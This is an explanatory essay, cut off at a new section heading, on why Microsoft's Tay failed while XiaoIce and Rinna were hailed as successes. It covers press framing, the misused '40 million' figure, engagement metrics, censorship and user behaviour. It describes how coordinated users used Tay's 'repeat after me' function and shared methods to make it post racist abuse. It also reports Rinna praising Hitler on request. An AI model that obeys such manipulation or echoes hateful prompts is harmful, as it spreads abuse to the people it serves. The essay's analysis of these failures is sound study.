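# Why Rinna and XiaoIce were read as the successful counterparts to Microsoft's Tay

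## What happened to Tay, and why was it compared with XiaoIce and Rinna?

Tay was a chatbot that Microsoft released on Twitter on 23 March 2016 and withdrew about 16 hours later, after it posted a stream of racist and abusive messages. It was a social chatbot, a program that holds casual conversation and keeps people company instead of completing a task. Microsoft already ran two others, XiaoIce in China and Rinna in Japan. Both had far larger audiences than Tay and neither had attracted similar headlines, so within days journalists and academics were asking why Microsoft's bots had fared so differently in different countries.

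### The three bots

XiaoIce (the name means "little ice") is the oldest of the three bots. Microsoft opened it to the public on 29 May 2014 on WeChat, a Chinese messaging app, and counted 1.5 million invitations to group chats in the first 72 hours. After six days Tencent, which owns WeChat, removed the bot, claiming that it collected users' birthdays, phone numbers and addresses. Microsoft denied this and accused Tencent of the "brutal murder" of an "innocent girl", as Global Voices reported in *Meet Xiaobing* (2014). In late June XiaoIce reappeared on Weibo, a Chinese site similar to Twitter, and gained more than 400,000 followers in about two days. Later articles that contrasted XiaoIce with Tay mostly left out that XiaoIce had also lost its first platform within a week, though over privacy rather than anything it had written.

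XiaoIce's persona was a teenage girl, sixteen in the Global Voices report and eighteen by the time Microsoft's engineers described the system in print. *The Design and Implementation of XiaoIce, an Empathetic Social Chatbot* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2018) traces the WeChat version of the character to conversations the team collected from millions of people. After setting aside those who swore or bullied, the team found that most of the remaining "desired" users were young women.

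Rinna, which plays a high-school girl, is the Japanese version of XiaoIce, and Zhou and colleagues treat it as the same chatbot under another name. Microsoft Japan launched it on the messaging app LINE on 31 July 2015. *りんな* (Wu, Ito and colleagues, 2016), a paper from the same month as Tay, reports that Rinna had more than 1.26 million LINE friends within a month and 2.119 million by the end of the year. Rinna joined Twitter only at the end of 2015 and soon had 30,000 followers there, so its audience was overwhelmingly on LINE. Users played word games with it, set alarms and asked for advice about love. Around Christmas 2015, they used the love-advice feature alone several hundred thousand times a day.

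Tay was Microsoft's American chatbot, aimed at 18- to 24-year-olds and released on Twitter and the messaging apps Kik and GroupMe. On launch day the company said it had built Tay from "relevant public data" and material by a staff that included improvisational comedians, and promised that Tay would get smarter the more people talked to it. Vanian (2016), in *Microsoft Unveils Sarcastic Millennial Chat Bot Powered By Artificial Intelligence*, reported this and named XiaoIce as Tay's forerunner. The comparison with XiaoIce therefore predates Tay's failure and began as an account of where Tay came from.

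When Microsoft called XiaoIce a success, it mainly meant that many people talked to it, and for a long time. The company's own measure was conversation-turns per session (CPS), the average number of exchanges in one conversation. Zhou and colleagues give a CPS of 5 for the first version of XiaoIce and 19 for the one launched in August 2015, and Wu and colleagues give about 19 for Rinna. A bot could score well on this measure and still write things that would embarrass its makers, but few of the people repeating the word "success" in March 2016 distinguished between holding users' attention and avoiding such output.

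### Sixteen hours on Twitter

Within hours of the launch, groups of users began trying to make Tay post the most offensive things they could think of. Many of them came from the message boards 4chan and 8chan, according to *Microsoft Says It's Deeply Sorry For Its Offensive Chat Bot* (Vanian, 2016). One easy method was to use the repeat function. Walker (2016) wrote the next day that users could make Tay post any words by telling it "repeat after me."

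Tay wrote other offensive messages without that trick. It denied the Holocaust, praised Hitler, abused women and called Donald Trump "the only hope we've got". It insulted the game developer Zoë Quinn, who blamed "content-neutral algorithms" in a tweet that Fortune (2016) reproduced. Users did not have to be determined trolls to get a bad reply. MIT Technology Review's *Why Microsoft Accidentally Unleashed a Neo-Nazi Sexbot* (2016) describes how its writer teased Tay for dodging a question about whether it preferred Katy Perry or Taylor Swift, and got back a sentence about rape.

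By the end, Tay had more than 50,000 Twitter followers and had sent over 96,000 tweets in 16 hours. That is about 100 a minute, far too many for staff to have read before they were posted. The total doesn't show what share of the tweets were offensive, but Microsoft deleted many of the worst. Snopes (2016) preserved Tay's sign-off, "c u soon humans need sleep now so many conversations today thx".

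Tay came back briefly on the morning of 30 March. It posted something about smoking drugs in front of the police, then fell into a loop, replying to itself and a few other accounts with "You are too fast, please take a rest" several times a second. The messages flooded the feeds of more than 200,000 followers, about four times as many as Tay had on the day it went offline. Microsoft made the account private and said it had put the bot online by accident during testing, as Meyer (2016) reported in *Microsoft's Tay 'AI' Bot Returns, Disastrously*. Nobody had attacked it this time. This second failure gets little attention in the comparisons with Asia, perhaps because a loop offers no lesson about culture.

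### Peter Lee's apology

Microsoft's account of the first failure changed over two days. The company described Tay as a machine learning project and attributed the inappropriate replies to its learning in an emailed statement quoted by Snopes. In another statement, quoted by MIT Technology Review, it blamed a "coordinated effort by some users". Then on 25 March Peter Lee, the head of Microsoft's research arm, published a signed apology, which most later comparisons draw on.

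Lee begins with regret for the "unintended offensive and hurtful tweets". He writes that Tay was not Microsoft's first such bot. In China, XiaoIce had some 40 million users and was "delighting with its stories and conversations". That experience led the company to wonder whether an AI like this would be "just as captivating in a radically different cultural environment", and Lee calls Tay "our first attempt to answer this question".

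In this passage, Lee says Microsoft was asking whether young Americans would enjoy the chatbot as much as Chinese users did. Tay gained 50,000 followers in a day, so the answer might well have been yes, but the question did not cover whether users would corrupt it. Lee also calls Tay the "first" attempt, although Rinna had been running in Japan for almost eight months. Unless Japan does not count as a radically different cultural environment from China, Microsoft had already tried the experiment once, and Lee leaves it out.

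*AI & Trust*, a teaching case from the University of Texas's Ethics Unwrapped, reprints the next, more technical part of Lee's apology. Lee says that the team had built in "a lot of filtering", run user studies with diverse groups and stress-tested the bot, and that Twitter was the "logical place" to reach a large number of people. Then a "coordinated attack by a subset of people exploited a vulnerability in Tay". He says Microsoft had prepared for many kinds of abuse but had made "a critical oversight for this specific attack".

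Lee did not say what the vulnerability was, and that omission did much to shape how the episode was later explained. Readers who wanted a technical explanation had only his word that a specific hole existed. The repeat function was the obvious candidate, but he neither confirmed nor ruled it out. His paragraph about China was more concrete and included a large figure, which gave readers material for a cultural explanation. Lee also connected the two explanations, writing that the challenges for such systems "are just as much social as they are technical".

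The claim that Microsoft could not have foreseen this is also questionable, because the general method was already public knowledge, whatever the particular flaw in Tay may have been. Fortune recalled that Gawker Media had got a Coca-Cola bot to retweet passages from *Mein Kampf* only the year before.

### How the press built the contrast

Some reporters mentioned XiaoIce before Lee published his apology. On 24 March, Public Radio Tulsa (2016) carried an NPR piece that compared the failed American bot with the Chinese one, "lauded for its ability to hold realistic conversations". But the apology gave the comparison an official source, and it quickly became established.

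The BBC's *Tay* quoted Lee on the vulnerability but still drew a cultural conclusion. It said that people in China had "reacted differently", and that western audiences will corrupt a chatbot they can influence, much as they might teach a Furby to swear. One launch in one western country is weak evidence for that. Motherboard reported that XiaoIce "never experienced the kind of abuse that plagued Tay", a stronger claim than Lee's remark about a "great experience". On Language Log, a blog by linguists, the sinologist Victor Mair sorted the bots under "Success" and "Failure", then asked in *AI for youth* why Chinese and Japanese users "never thought much of messing around with it".

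Mair's own post linked to a Kotaku report that Japanese Twitter users had begun asking Rinna about Hitler as soon as the news about Tay arrived, and that some of the answers were friendly to him. Kotaku's headline, however, was about Rinna turning into an *otaku*, a geek obsessed with anime, and that was the part that spread. A few days later SoraNews24 concluded that each country gets "the technologically groundbreaking artificial intelligence chatbot we deserve", with North America getting a genocidal maniac and Japan a chirpy anime fan with hay fever.

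Two American writers suggested that Chinese state censorship explained the difference. Tracy, in *In Contrast to Tay, Microsoft's Chinese Chatbot, Xiaolce, Is Actually Pleasant*, considered whether the Chinese are nicer than Americans but decided that the Great Firewall, China's system for blocking foreign websites, was the likelier cause. Peter Bright argued the censorship explanation more fully in Ars Technica, and Santa Clara University's ethics centre quoted his argument at length the following week. Bright acknowledged that it was still unsettled why Tay turned nasty when XiaoIce did not, writing, "Researchers are probably trying to figure that one out".

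These stories contain mistakes, including one about timing that affects the comparison. Rinna had been on LINE since the previous July and on Twitter for about three months, and Kotaku correctly reported that it came before Tay. SoraNews24, however, wrote that Microsoft had "recently" unveiled several regional versions of one bot, and that Rinna "almost immediately" became an anime lover while Tay became a racist. That account makes the two look like a controlled experiment in which the same program was released to two publics at the same time.

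The other mistake concerns the figure of 40 million, which articles used to count different things. Two weeks before Tay's release, Vanian's *How a Microsoft Research Project Captured the Hearts of Millions* (2016) gave it as the number of XiaoIce's followers on Weibo. Bright gave it as a number of conversations. In 2015 GeekWire had used it for smartphone owners in China and Japan combined. Tracy printed it alongside two older numbers as though all three were current. The New York Times' *For Sympathetic Ear, More Chinese Turn to Smartphone Program* (2015) had reported 20 million registered users, and Microsoft's *Meet XiaoIce, Cortana's Little Sister* (2014) had reported 850,000 Weibo followers.

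| Date | Figure for XiaoIce | Source |
|---|---|---|
| September 2014 | 850,000 Weibo followers; 500 million conversations | Microsoft |
| July 2015 | 20 million registered users | The New York Times |
| August 2015 | more than 10 billion conversations | Zhou and colleagues |
| 2015 | 40 million smartphone owners, China and Japan | GeekWire |
| 10 March 2016 | 40 million Weibo followers, 15 million of them chatting | Vanian |
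| 25 March 2016 | 40 million people using it in China | Lee, in BBC |
| Late March 2016 | 40 million conversations | Bright, in Ars Technica |

"Conversations" is plainly wrong, because XiaoIce had held more than ten times that many by its first autumn and at least 250 times that many by August 2015. "Followers on Weibo" is very doubtful, since it would require almost fiftyfold growth in eighteen months. The figure does fit users across all platforms. Zhou and colleagues, who count every subscriber as an active user, give 20 million for the version launched in August 2015 and 150 million for the one launched a year later. If GeekWire's wording is accurate, the total may also have included Rinna's roughly two million users, in which case Lee attributed some Japanese users to China.

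The error in the number of conversations makes XiaoIce look less tested than it was. Ten billion conversations without a scandal on Tay's scale is a much more impressive record than 40 million, provided someone could notice when a conversation went wrong.

### The comparison in later teaching

Tay soon became a teaching example. A year after its launch, *TayTweets with Trolls*, a student piece for a Harvard course, used it to show that even the best algorithm is useless without good training data. The Texas teaching case is much more recent. It cites events of July 2025, and a Spanish version, Ethics Unwrapped's *IA y confianza* (2025), followed that August. Both versions present XiaoIce as the bot Microsoft had already released successfully in China, and Tay as the betrayal of trust. The English version supports its account of XiaoIce with a message rate that matches Microsoft's 2014 blog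 post and a warm quotation from a Microsoft researcher. It leaves out Rinna, and its questions for students cover trust and regulation but not why the two bots differed.

No retrospective seems to have reexamined the question for Tay's tenth anniversary in March 2026. Shorter retellings still repeat the old contrast, and now attribute more to Microsoft than Lee wrote. *Why, though?*, an undated look back in The Hustle, attributes to Microsoft the statement that about 40 million people in China had talked to its bot "without issue".

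## How well did Rinna and XiaoIce actually behave?

Neither Rinna nor XiaoIce seems to have produced anything like Tay's stream of abuse, but both behaved worse than the comparison with Tay suggests. Rinna praised Hitler when Twitter users asked it to, XiaoIce avoided questions about Chinese politics, and Tencent twice removed XiaoIce from one of its apps.

### Rinna's answers about Hitler

Kotaku's *Meanwhile In Japan, Microsoft's AI Chatbot Has Become An Otaku* translates about half a dozen of Rinna's Twitter replies from March 2016. When a user told it to praise Hitler, Rinna answered, "I love [him]." The user asked whether Hitler was a relative, and Rinna replied, "It would seem that way to me. lol". Rinna also agreed when people asked whether it respected Hitler or thought he was a god. But when someone asked whether it hated him, it replied, "I hate Hitler as well."

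Other answers made no sense. Rinna told several people something about green onions knowing Hitler. It answered "Heil Hitler" with "Heil Brocken", which Kotaku's writer thought was a reference to a character in the manga *Kinnikuman*.

Rinna mostly agreed with whatever the question assumed and had no consistent view of Hitler. That is less alarming than Tay's Holocaust denial, though anyone could get a screenshot of Microsoft's schoolgirl chatbot praising Hitler with a single message. The replies also suggest that Rinna had no topic filter (a rule or classifier that stops a chatbot from discussing listed subjects) for Hitler's name on Twitter at the time. Kotaku did not count how many people asked or how often Rinna gave a harmless answer, so nobody can calculate a failure rate from these examples.

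The timing matters more than the rate. Kotaku found such questions only in the 24 hours after the news about Tay reached Japan. Before that, Rinna had been chatting about anime. Phrase counts by Wu and colleagues show that its LINE users had been rude to it, but swearing at a bot is different from trying to make it praise a dictator. So Rinna's eight quiet months are weak evidence that it could withstand provocation. Few people seem to have publicly provoked it in this way during those months, and it failed within a day once they did.

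The months that followed, when Rinna stayed online, provide better evidence in its favour. In *Microsoft's Japanese schoolgirl AI has fallen into a deep, creepy depression* (October 2016), Chiel mentioned incidents of Rinna "chatting about Hitler or mocking Microsoft itself" but judged that it "mostly keeps things upbeat and friendly". In *Microsoft Japan's AI Girl Rinna Appears in Live-Action TV Special* (2016), Sherman described a bot famous for "machine gun talk" and for quick, harsh answers like a real teenager's. Mocking Microsoft was arguably in character for such a persona, and users could find its rude replies charming.

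### The "depressed" blog

The depression in Chiel's headline refers to a blog that Rinna appeared to be writing that month. The first entries were happy accounts of filming a television drama. By 5 October they had turned into complaints that nobody had noticed how sad Rinna was, followed by "I hate everyone" and "I WANT TO DISAPPEAR". Brown's *Microsoft Japan's A.I. Teenage Chatbot Grows Depressed* presented this as the latest in a run of Microsoft chatbot failures that included Tay and the Hitler replies, but allowed that it could be a marketing trick.

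Rinna's dark blog posts were almost certainly promotion for a television programme. According to Sherman, Fuji TV launched the blog and used it to announce Rinna's part in *Yo nimo Kimyō na Monogatari* (*Tales of the Unusual*), a long-running series of eerie stories. The programme was due to air on 8 October, three days after the darkest posts. Her segment was titled "Friends Forever", which fits her complaint that she had no friends. The page's design also borrowed from horror films. As a reader kept scrolling, the page filled with heavy dark text and reloaded.

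Meanwhile, the chatbot itself was still talking cheerfully to fans on Twitter, and Chiel bet that the blog's author was "someone distinctly human". Tyrsina (2016), in *Microsoft's Japanese AI Rinna has a meltdown over acting and friendship challenges*, reported that by 6 October the front page carried a message describing the posts as a "rehearsal" for the television role. None of these articles names the writer, and Chiel's includes no response from Microsoft Japan. But the posts were publicity for a drama, so they should not count for or against the chatbot.

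### What XiaoIce would not discuss

The best-known tests of XiaoIce were about politics and came eight months after Tay. In November 2016 the website China Digital Times drew attention to screenshots posted by Chinese dissidents, including Su Yutong, who lives in Germany and had tried several banned topics on the bot. CNN's *Microsoft's Chinese chatbot won't talk about Tiananmen or Xi Jinping* (2016) describes further tests by its reporters. When asked about the Dalai Lama, XiaoIce replied, "If you like me, why would you talk like this to me?" It also evaded questions about the 1989 Tiananmen Square crackdown, China's president, Xi Jinping, and Donald Trump, who had just won the American election.

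Microsoft declined to comment to CNN, but *Microsoft Confirms Its Chinese-Language Chatbot Filters Certain Topics* (Lui, 2016) quotes a statement the company gave Fortune four days later: "we have implemented filtering on a range of topics." Microsoft did not list the topics, so it never confirmed a political filter. But XiaoIce had repeatedly dodged questions on subjects that Chinese censors police, which leaves little doubt that politics was one of the filtered topics. XiaoIce also dodged questions about Trump, which suggests that the filter covered more than the standard banned subjects.

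Lui also quoted XiaoIce's answer to a question containing the words "topple the Communist Party": "Am I stupid? Once I answer you'd take a screengrab". This may have been an editorial response, which staff write in advance for when no suitable or safe reply is available. It may equally have come from a wary Chinese internet user, since XiaoIce drew its conversational material from Chinese websites.

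These tests don't show how XiaoIce would have handled the messages that caused Tay to fail. The testers were interested in censorship, and CNN describes no attempt to make XiaoIce insult women or an ethnic group. Fortune could not test the bot at all. Microsoft's statement also gave no starting date for the filtering, so the filter may not have been in place when Tay failed in March.

### Two removals by Tencent

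Tencent first removed XiaoIce in 2014, from WeChat, over privacy, so the removal is weak evidence of how the bot behaved in conversation. The ban had ended by November 2016, when CNN listed WeChat among XiaoIce's platforms.

XiaoIce was removed a second time, this time over a reply. In March 2017 Tencent added two chatbots to QQ, its other large messaging app: XiaoIce, which English-language reports of the affair call XiaoBing or Little Bing, and BabyQ, a penguin character from the Chinese company Turing Robot. In early August Tencent took both offline after users shared politically awkward answers. XiaoIce had apparently told someone that its "China dream" was to go to America. Liu explains in *My China Dream is moving to the United States* that Xi Jinping coined the phrase as a slogan for his campaign to strengthen the nation.

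BabyQ was much blunter. It answered "no" when a user asked whether it loved the Communist Party, according to SBS's *Chinese chatbots pulled after going rogue*. When another user wrote "Long live the Communist Party", BabyQ asked whether "such a corrupt and incompetent political regime" could live forever. Within days, its developer's website was running a tamer version, which offered to change the topic when Reuters asked about the party.

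BabyQ and XiaoIce are easy to confuse. In *Chinese chatbots shut down after anti-government posts*, the BBC wrote that both were apparently criticising the government, but every political answer it attributed to a specific bot came from BabyQ. It also called them "the Tencent chatbots" and added that Microsoft had had "a similar experience" with Tay, without mentioning that Microsoft had built XiaoIce. A reader could easily have concluded that Microsoft had avoided such trouble in China.

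The evidence against XiaoIce is thin. It consists of one reply, which *Uh Oh* (Darrow, 2017) traced through the Financial Times to screen grabs on another site. Tencent did not discuss the reply, but said in a statement that Business Insider printed and the AI Incident Database preserves that outside companies provided the chatbots and that it was "adjusting" the services. Liu could not establish whether Tencent had acted on its own or on government orders. If the screen grab is genuine, however, XiaoIce's topic filter had gaps nine months after the dissidents' tests. The official China News Service had already warned in April that the QQ bots could be "extremely unstable and susceptible to attack", which is close to Peter Lee's explanation of Tay's failure.

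The academic study *Programmatic Dreams* (Xu, 2018) places the censorship of the two bots on WeChat, while the news reports place it on QQ. A reader who combined the study's account with the events of 2014 might conclude that Tencent banned XiaoIce from WeChat for criticising the Communist Party, but none of the reports supports that.

### What Microsoft counted as success

In the same article that reported the filtering, Lui called XiaoIce "a runaway success compared with Tay", based on its audience of more than 40 million users. CNN, citing Microsoft, had instead reported that 40 million people chatted with XiaoIce every day. The figure had already been used to mean several different things.

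Microsoft's two main measures were audience size and conversation-turns per session (CPS). Wu and colleagues calculated CPS by dividing the number of message-and-reply pairs by the number of sessions, with a session ending once the user had been silent for 30 minutes. Rinna averaged about 19. Zhou and colleagues report an average of 23 for XiaoIce, and stress that this is higher than for other chatbots and even for conversations between humans. The papers are more than two years apart, and XiaoIce's own figure in August 2015 was also 19, so the difference doesn't show that XiaoIce was more engaging than Rinna.

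Microsoft tried to maximize CPS as well as measure it. Zhou and colleagues model a conversation as a series of decisions. At each turn the bot picks a reply, the user's response supplies a reward, and the best policy is the one with the highest expected CPS. The team knew that a bot could inflate CPS for a while with replies such as "I don't understand, what do you mean?" People soon tire of such a bot, so the team averaged CPS over one to six months and also tracked the number of active users.

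Measuring a chatbot by conversation turns per session (CPS) discourages dull replies but does little to prevent harmful ones. Suppose someone spends an hour trying to make Rinna praise Hitler, sending 40 messages and getting 40 answers. That session has a CPS of 40, about twice Rinna's average. A vile answer lowers the score only if it drives people away, and a troll who is getting what he wants has reason to continue. Tay may therefore have scored fairly well on this measure during its 16 hours on Twitter.

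Wu and colleagues also classified users by the feelings their messages showed towards Rinna, and found about three positive users for every negative one. Like CPS and audience size, this ratio doesn't measure how well the bot itself behaved. To measure that, someone would have to read a sample of its replies and count the bad ones.

Microsoft had commercial reasons to care about engagement. Ken Sano, a business development manager there, told The Japan Times (2015) that LINE users disliked getting too many sales notifications from brands and wanted "an account that is more engaging, not just pushing sales". Sano added that some brands were interested in engaging with users this way, but that doing it by hand was too expensive. Rinna's later employers also judged it by engagement. Avex, the entertainment company that gave it a record contract in April 2019, advertised Rinna's 7.8 million users.

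### Different ideas of misbehaviour

People in different countries also watched for different faults. Tay's American critics objected to racism, abuse of women and praise for Hitler. On QQ, XiaoIce's remark about moving to America caused trouble, though it would hardly have made news on an American platform. According to the BBC, a former Tencent employee told the newspaper Apple Daily that the QQ app's developers had clearly had universal values in mind, not "Chinese characteristics".

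XiaoIce could offend Chinese censors by answering some questions, but foreign critics objected when it evaded them. Patrick Poon, a researcher at Amnesty International, told CNN that if Microsoft had programmed the evasions, it was "legitimizing what the Chinese government is doing".

Censorship also affects the surviving evidence. Santa Clara University's ethics centre quoted the argument that users could not teach XiaoIce about the Tiananmen massacre because censors would delete such messages anyway. Censors would presumably delete XiaoIce's own public replies on the subject too, so a clean political record in China partly reflects censorship. It is less clear that they would have deleted racist or sexist replies as quickly. The reports of 2016 and 2017 describe no outbreak of such replies from XiaoIce, nor any attempt to provoke one.

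## Did the users make the difference?

A small, organised group of users helped to wreck Tay, but that is poor evidence about Americans in general. Rinna's Japanese users were also much ruder than the press assumed. Chinese censorship may have kept some political provocation away from XiaoIce, but it can't explain Rinna, because Japan had no comparable censorship.

Writers in 2016 often did not distinguish national culture from censorship. Study Breaks' *The TayTweets Debacle Is Proof of the Internet's Hopelessness* did, observing that a typical XiaoIce conversation contained no Hitler and no personal insults, but also no Tiananmen and no complaints about the government. It credited censorship, not a more polite society. If good manners protected the Asian bots, Rinna's users should have been polite to it, but if censorship did, Rinna should have failed as Tay did, because it ran in Japan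 without China's censorship.

### The chatbot each country deserved

SoraNews24 joked that each country gets the chatbot it deserves. Its article described Tay and Rinna as "more or less the same artificial intelligence" and argued that each bot learned its character from the people who talked to it. It attributed the difference between them to Tay's exposure to Twitter trolls and Rinna's conversations with people who liked anime and suffered from hay fever. The article added that Rinna had stayed so civil and so close to its users' interests that many of them wondered whether a human was operating it.

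As evidence, SoraNews24 reproduced two of Rinna's tweets, dated 22 and 23 March 2016. In one, Rinna complains of hay fever and attaches a photograph, and in the other, Rinna announces a dream of eradicating Japanese cedar pollen. Both look like stand-alone posts rather than replies, and the first went out before Tay launched. They show that the account posted about pollen in pollen season. Users may have taught Rinna to do that, but Microsoft's staff could just as easily have written the posts.

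On Language Log, Victor Mair raised the question of national culture by asking why users of the English bot had "wasted so little time in training it to be vulgar" when Chinese and Japanese users had hardly bothered. He gave no evidence for this claim about Chinese and Japanese users, and neither did his readers. Nearly all of the ten comments under the post are about how to spell, pronounce or interpret XiaoIce's name.

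The English-language articles drew on Japanese sites for their descriptions of Rinna. SoraNews24 credited ITmedia, a technology news site, and Kotaku credited Togetter, where people collect tweets on a subject. Kotaku reported from Togetter that Rinna had learned to talk like an *otaku* and got excited about the anime *Love Live* and *Mr. Osomatsu*, which described Rinna's interests without drawing a conclusion about Japan. SoraNews24's writer introduced the lesson about the two countries with the words "Thinking about it", which suggests it was more an afterthought than a finding.

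Five years after Tay's withdrawal, the Japanese dialogue-systems researcher Mikio Nakano drew a different lesson from it. Writing in the Information Processing Society of Japan's *IPSJ Magazine* (2021), he concluded that developers need better ways to build and test systems so that the systems avoid inappropriate statements. He also warned that people don't always converse appropriately, so a system shouldn't necessarily take them as its model. He did not mention the users' nationality. He could easily have compared Tay unfavorably with Rinna, since the editor's introduction to the same special feature recalled that people had found talking to Rinna like talking to a real person.

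### What Rinna's users typed

The best test of the idea that Japanese users were gentler comes from Microsoft Japan itself. Wu and colleagues list the 30 phrases that users typed to Rinna most often, giving each one's frequency as a percentage of the commonest, *un* ("yeah"). These are some of them:

| Phrase | Meaning | Frequency (*un* = 100%) |
|---|---|---|
| うん | yeah | 100.0% |
| は？ | huh? | 62.6% |
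| りんな | Rinna | 47.3% |
| しね | die | 37.4% |
| はい | yes | 26.0% |
| 死ね | die (written with a Chinese character) | 18.4% |
| まんこ | vulgar word for the female genitals | 13.5% |
| ちんこ | vulgar word for the penis | 12.0% |
| きも | gross | 11.9% |
| ごめん | sorry | 11.0% |
| すき | like, love | 10.7% |
| 好き | like, love (written with a Chinese character) | 10.3% |

"Die" was the fourth most common phrase even counting only its first spelling. Its two spellings together reach 55.8%, which would rank it third, ahead of the bot's own name. Users typed it more than two and a half times as often as the two spellings of "like" combined. The two sexual words together were about as common as the standard word for "yes".

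The count for the first spelling may slightly overstate the hostility, because Japanese speakers also end harmless sentences with the sounds *shi ne*, roughly "and so, you know". It is unclear from the paper whether the team counted only whole messages or also words inside longer ones. The second spelling has no such harmless meaning, and it alone is nearly as common as both spellings of "like" together.

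This is compatible with the finding that positive users outnumbered negative ones by about three to one, because the table counts phrases rather than people, and one user can type "die" many times. A friendly majority and a minority that sent many hostile messages would produce both results. The minority may also have been large. Rinna had more than two million LINE friends, so unless the great majority of them were neutral, the ratio implies hundreds of thousands of negative users, several times Tay's whole following on the day it went offline.

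The figures rule out the idea that Japanese users were too polite to abuse a chatbot. They don't show that Japanese users were worse than American ones. Microsoft published no such list for Tay or XiaoIce, so nobody can rank the three audiences by politeness. Wu and colleagues treated the frequency of "die" as a sign of dissatisfaction and named raising user satisfaction as their next challenge. Their paper doesn't discuss whether such users might make Rinna abusive too.

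### Insulting a bot and making it insult others

People are commonly rude to chatbots. *Talking to Bots* (Neff and Nagy, 2016), an academic article about how Twitter users understood Tay, cites a 2001 study in which people tended to dominate chatbots, be rude to them and assume they were stupid. It also cites later work in which people regularly used swear words and sexual words with them. Telling Rinna to die fits that pattern and doesn't need to be explained by Japanese culture.

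However, abusing a bot is different from making it abusive. A user who insults a bot may be annoyed by a silly answer or just joking, and the bot's reply hardly matters. Someone who wants the bot to praise Hitler has to find a message that produces that reply, and may have to try several wordings. If they find one that works, they can share it with people who would never have found it themselves.

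According to a reporter whom Neff and Nagy cite, Tay's attackers posted screenshots of their private conversations with it on 4chan and 8chan and explained how to use its repeat function to make it send racist statements. Because attackers can share methods like this, a coordinated attack can succeed with few people, whereas "die" could only become the fourth most common phrase among an audience of two million because users typed it an enormous number of times.

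It might have taken only a few users to break Tay. Suppose, for illustration, that 200 people each sent it one message a minute for three hours. They would make up 0.4% of its 50,000 or so followers, but they would send 36,000 messages, equal to more than a third of the tweets Tay posted in its 16 hours. The true number of people is unknown, because Peter Lee's apology mentioned only "a subset of people". They took part because they wanted to break the bot, and anyone who could write English could join them from any country, so it would be rash to infer the character of American internet users from them.

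Many commentators blamed Tay's users, or went further and blamed humanity. Wired's *It's Your Fault Microsoft's Teen AI Turned Into Such a Jerk* (2016) argued that modern AI tends to mirror people and that "we ourselves are flawed". It quoted Oren Etzioni, head of the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence, on "garbage in, garbage out". But it also quoted Dennis Mortensen, who ran an AI scheduling company, as saying that Microsoft had chosen to let Tay take in new conversations continually. Santa Clara University's *Tay and Xiaoice have much to tell us* complained that many stories ignored the group who had deliberately polluted the bot, and treated Tay as a mirror of online conversation in general.

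The public was also drawn to the idea that Tay reflected its users. Neff and Nagy collected 1,000 tweets about Tay, each from a different user, and identified two main reactions. Some people saw Tay as a threat, a first step towards the killer machines of science fiction. Others saw it as a victim of human nastiness and blamed Twitter, millennials or society at large. Neff and Nagy found both views unsatisfactory because the first puts all the responsibility on runaway technology and the second puts it all on people's morals.

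Some Japanese users asked Rinna about Hitler as soon as they heard about Tay. This partly answers Mair's question, since a few people did think of messing around with Rinna once the news had given them the idea. But the reports describe scattered curiosity and mention no group that shared methods and kept going until Rinna broke.

### An organised minority

Neff and Nagy make the best case for blaming the users. They argue that "functionally similar code" produced very different results in China and the United States, and that the platforms' different features can't fully explain this. They conclude that "a group of organized users and a platform-specific culture" turned a program that had worked well elsewhere into an embarrassment. The argument requires only that an English-speaking subculture enjoyed this kind of sabotage, already had places to organise it, and noticed Tay on its first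 day. It doesn't depend on national character.

Within two sentences, "functionally similar" becomes "the same code", a much stronger claim. If the programs were identical, any difference in outcome must come from their surroundings, but if they were only similar, a small difference between them could be the cause, such as a feature that let users dictate Tay's tweets. Neff and Nagy didn't inspect either program, and they state that they didn't aim to explain how Tay became antisocial. The tweets they studied were all about Tay, so they had no Chinese users to compare. They also submitted their article, which describes XiaoIce as "by all accounts" better socialised, by the end of August 2016, before the November tests that exposed XiaoIce's political evasions.

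The users did differ in one narrower way. A motivated group with a shared method found Tay within hours of its launch, and there is no sign that such a group found Rinna in its first eight months or XiaoIce before March 2016. But this difference involves a small number of people who happened to turn up, and it doesn't show how Rinna or XiaoIce would have coped with a similar group.

### Censorship as protection

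In an Ars Technica article that Santa Clara University quotes, Peter Bright suggested two ways Chinese censorship could have protected XiaoIce. Censors delete forbidden posts, so the bot can't learn from them. Users who know that a website may close their accounts also restrain themselves and send fewer such messages. Bright presented this as a tempting intuition, and wrote only that control and restraint "may well protect the bot".

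Vanian, writing in Fortune, was more confident. He said XiaoIce had learned its language from a heavily censored web and local watchdogs would probably shut down any trolls, so the bot was "unlikely to say much that is out of line". But he qualified this by saying that the language was inoffensive "at least to China's authorities". The qualification is important because a government can be strict about criticism of the Communist Party and much less interested in whether a chatbot is rude about women.

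Santa Clara University also speculated that people who have to censor themselves all day might find a chatbot's robotic and inauthentic voice less jarring. This could at most explain why XiaoIce was popular. It's also hard to reconcile with the New York Times description, quoted on the same page, of users who confided in XiaoIce about broken hearts and lost jobs and often told it "I love you".

Later writers repeated the censorship argument without adding evidence. The 2017 Harvard student post reported speculation that Americans' free speech protections may explain why Tay failed and XiaoIce never did. But those protections restrain the government, not private companies, so they did not oblige Twitter to host abuse or prevent Microsoft from deleting it. New America's *The Perfect Tweetstorm* (2019) still cited XiaoIce as a successful bot in a place "where free speech is more restricted",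 although it mainly argued that Tay failed because of a series of design choices.

Rinna's record is evidence against Bright's explanation, because it shows that a Microsoft chatbot could avoid a scandal like Tay's without state censorship. Rinna used XiaoIce's technology in Japan, where no censors deleted its users' messages and those users plainly felt free to write whatever they liked. It still ran for eight months without such a scandal. A defender of Bright could point out that Rinna gave some embarrassing answers once people asked about Hitler, while nobody reported the same of XiaoIce. But the published tests of XiaoIce covered Chinese politics, so they don't show how it would have answered the same questions.

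Evidence from China also counts against the simple version of the argument. Bright's own example was the Tiananmen massacre, but XiaoIce gave evasive answers on that subject, and Lui quoted its reply about toppling the Communist Party, so forbidden words could reach the bot. Some of the testers were dissidents, so the answers are weak evidence of how much an ordinary user in China held back.

Even the censored web supplied some abusive language, since Microsoft's engineers had to exclude people who swore or bullied when they designed XiaoIce's persona. Fear for their accounts did not stop users from sharing a screenshot of the bot's "China dream" answer in 2017.

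Microsoft's own filtering weakens the idea that deletion and self-restraint were enough. The company told Lui that it filtered topics to create "the best experience for everyone chatting with Xiaoice". It would have had less need for a filter if deletion and self-restraint had already kept dangerous topics away. But the filter also suggests a better argument that censorship mattered than the one Bright made. A company that wants to stay in business in China has to anticipate forbidden subjects, so it has a strong reason to build and maintain a topic filter. On this account, the state affected XiaoIce mainly through Microsoft's engineers. This is an inference, because Microsoft never confirmed that political pressure was its motive. The argument would explain XiaoIce's evasiveness about Tiananmen much better than it would explain any lack of racism or sexism in its replies.

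## Did the platform, the filtering or the design make the difference?

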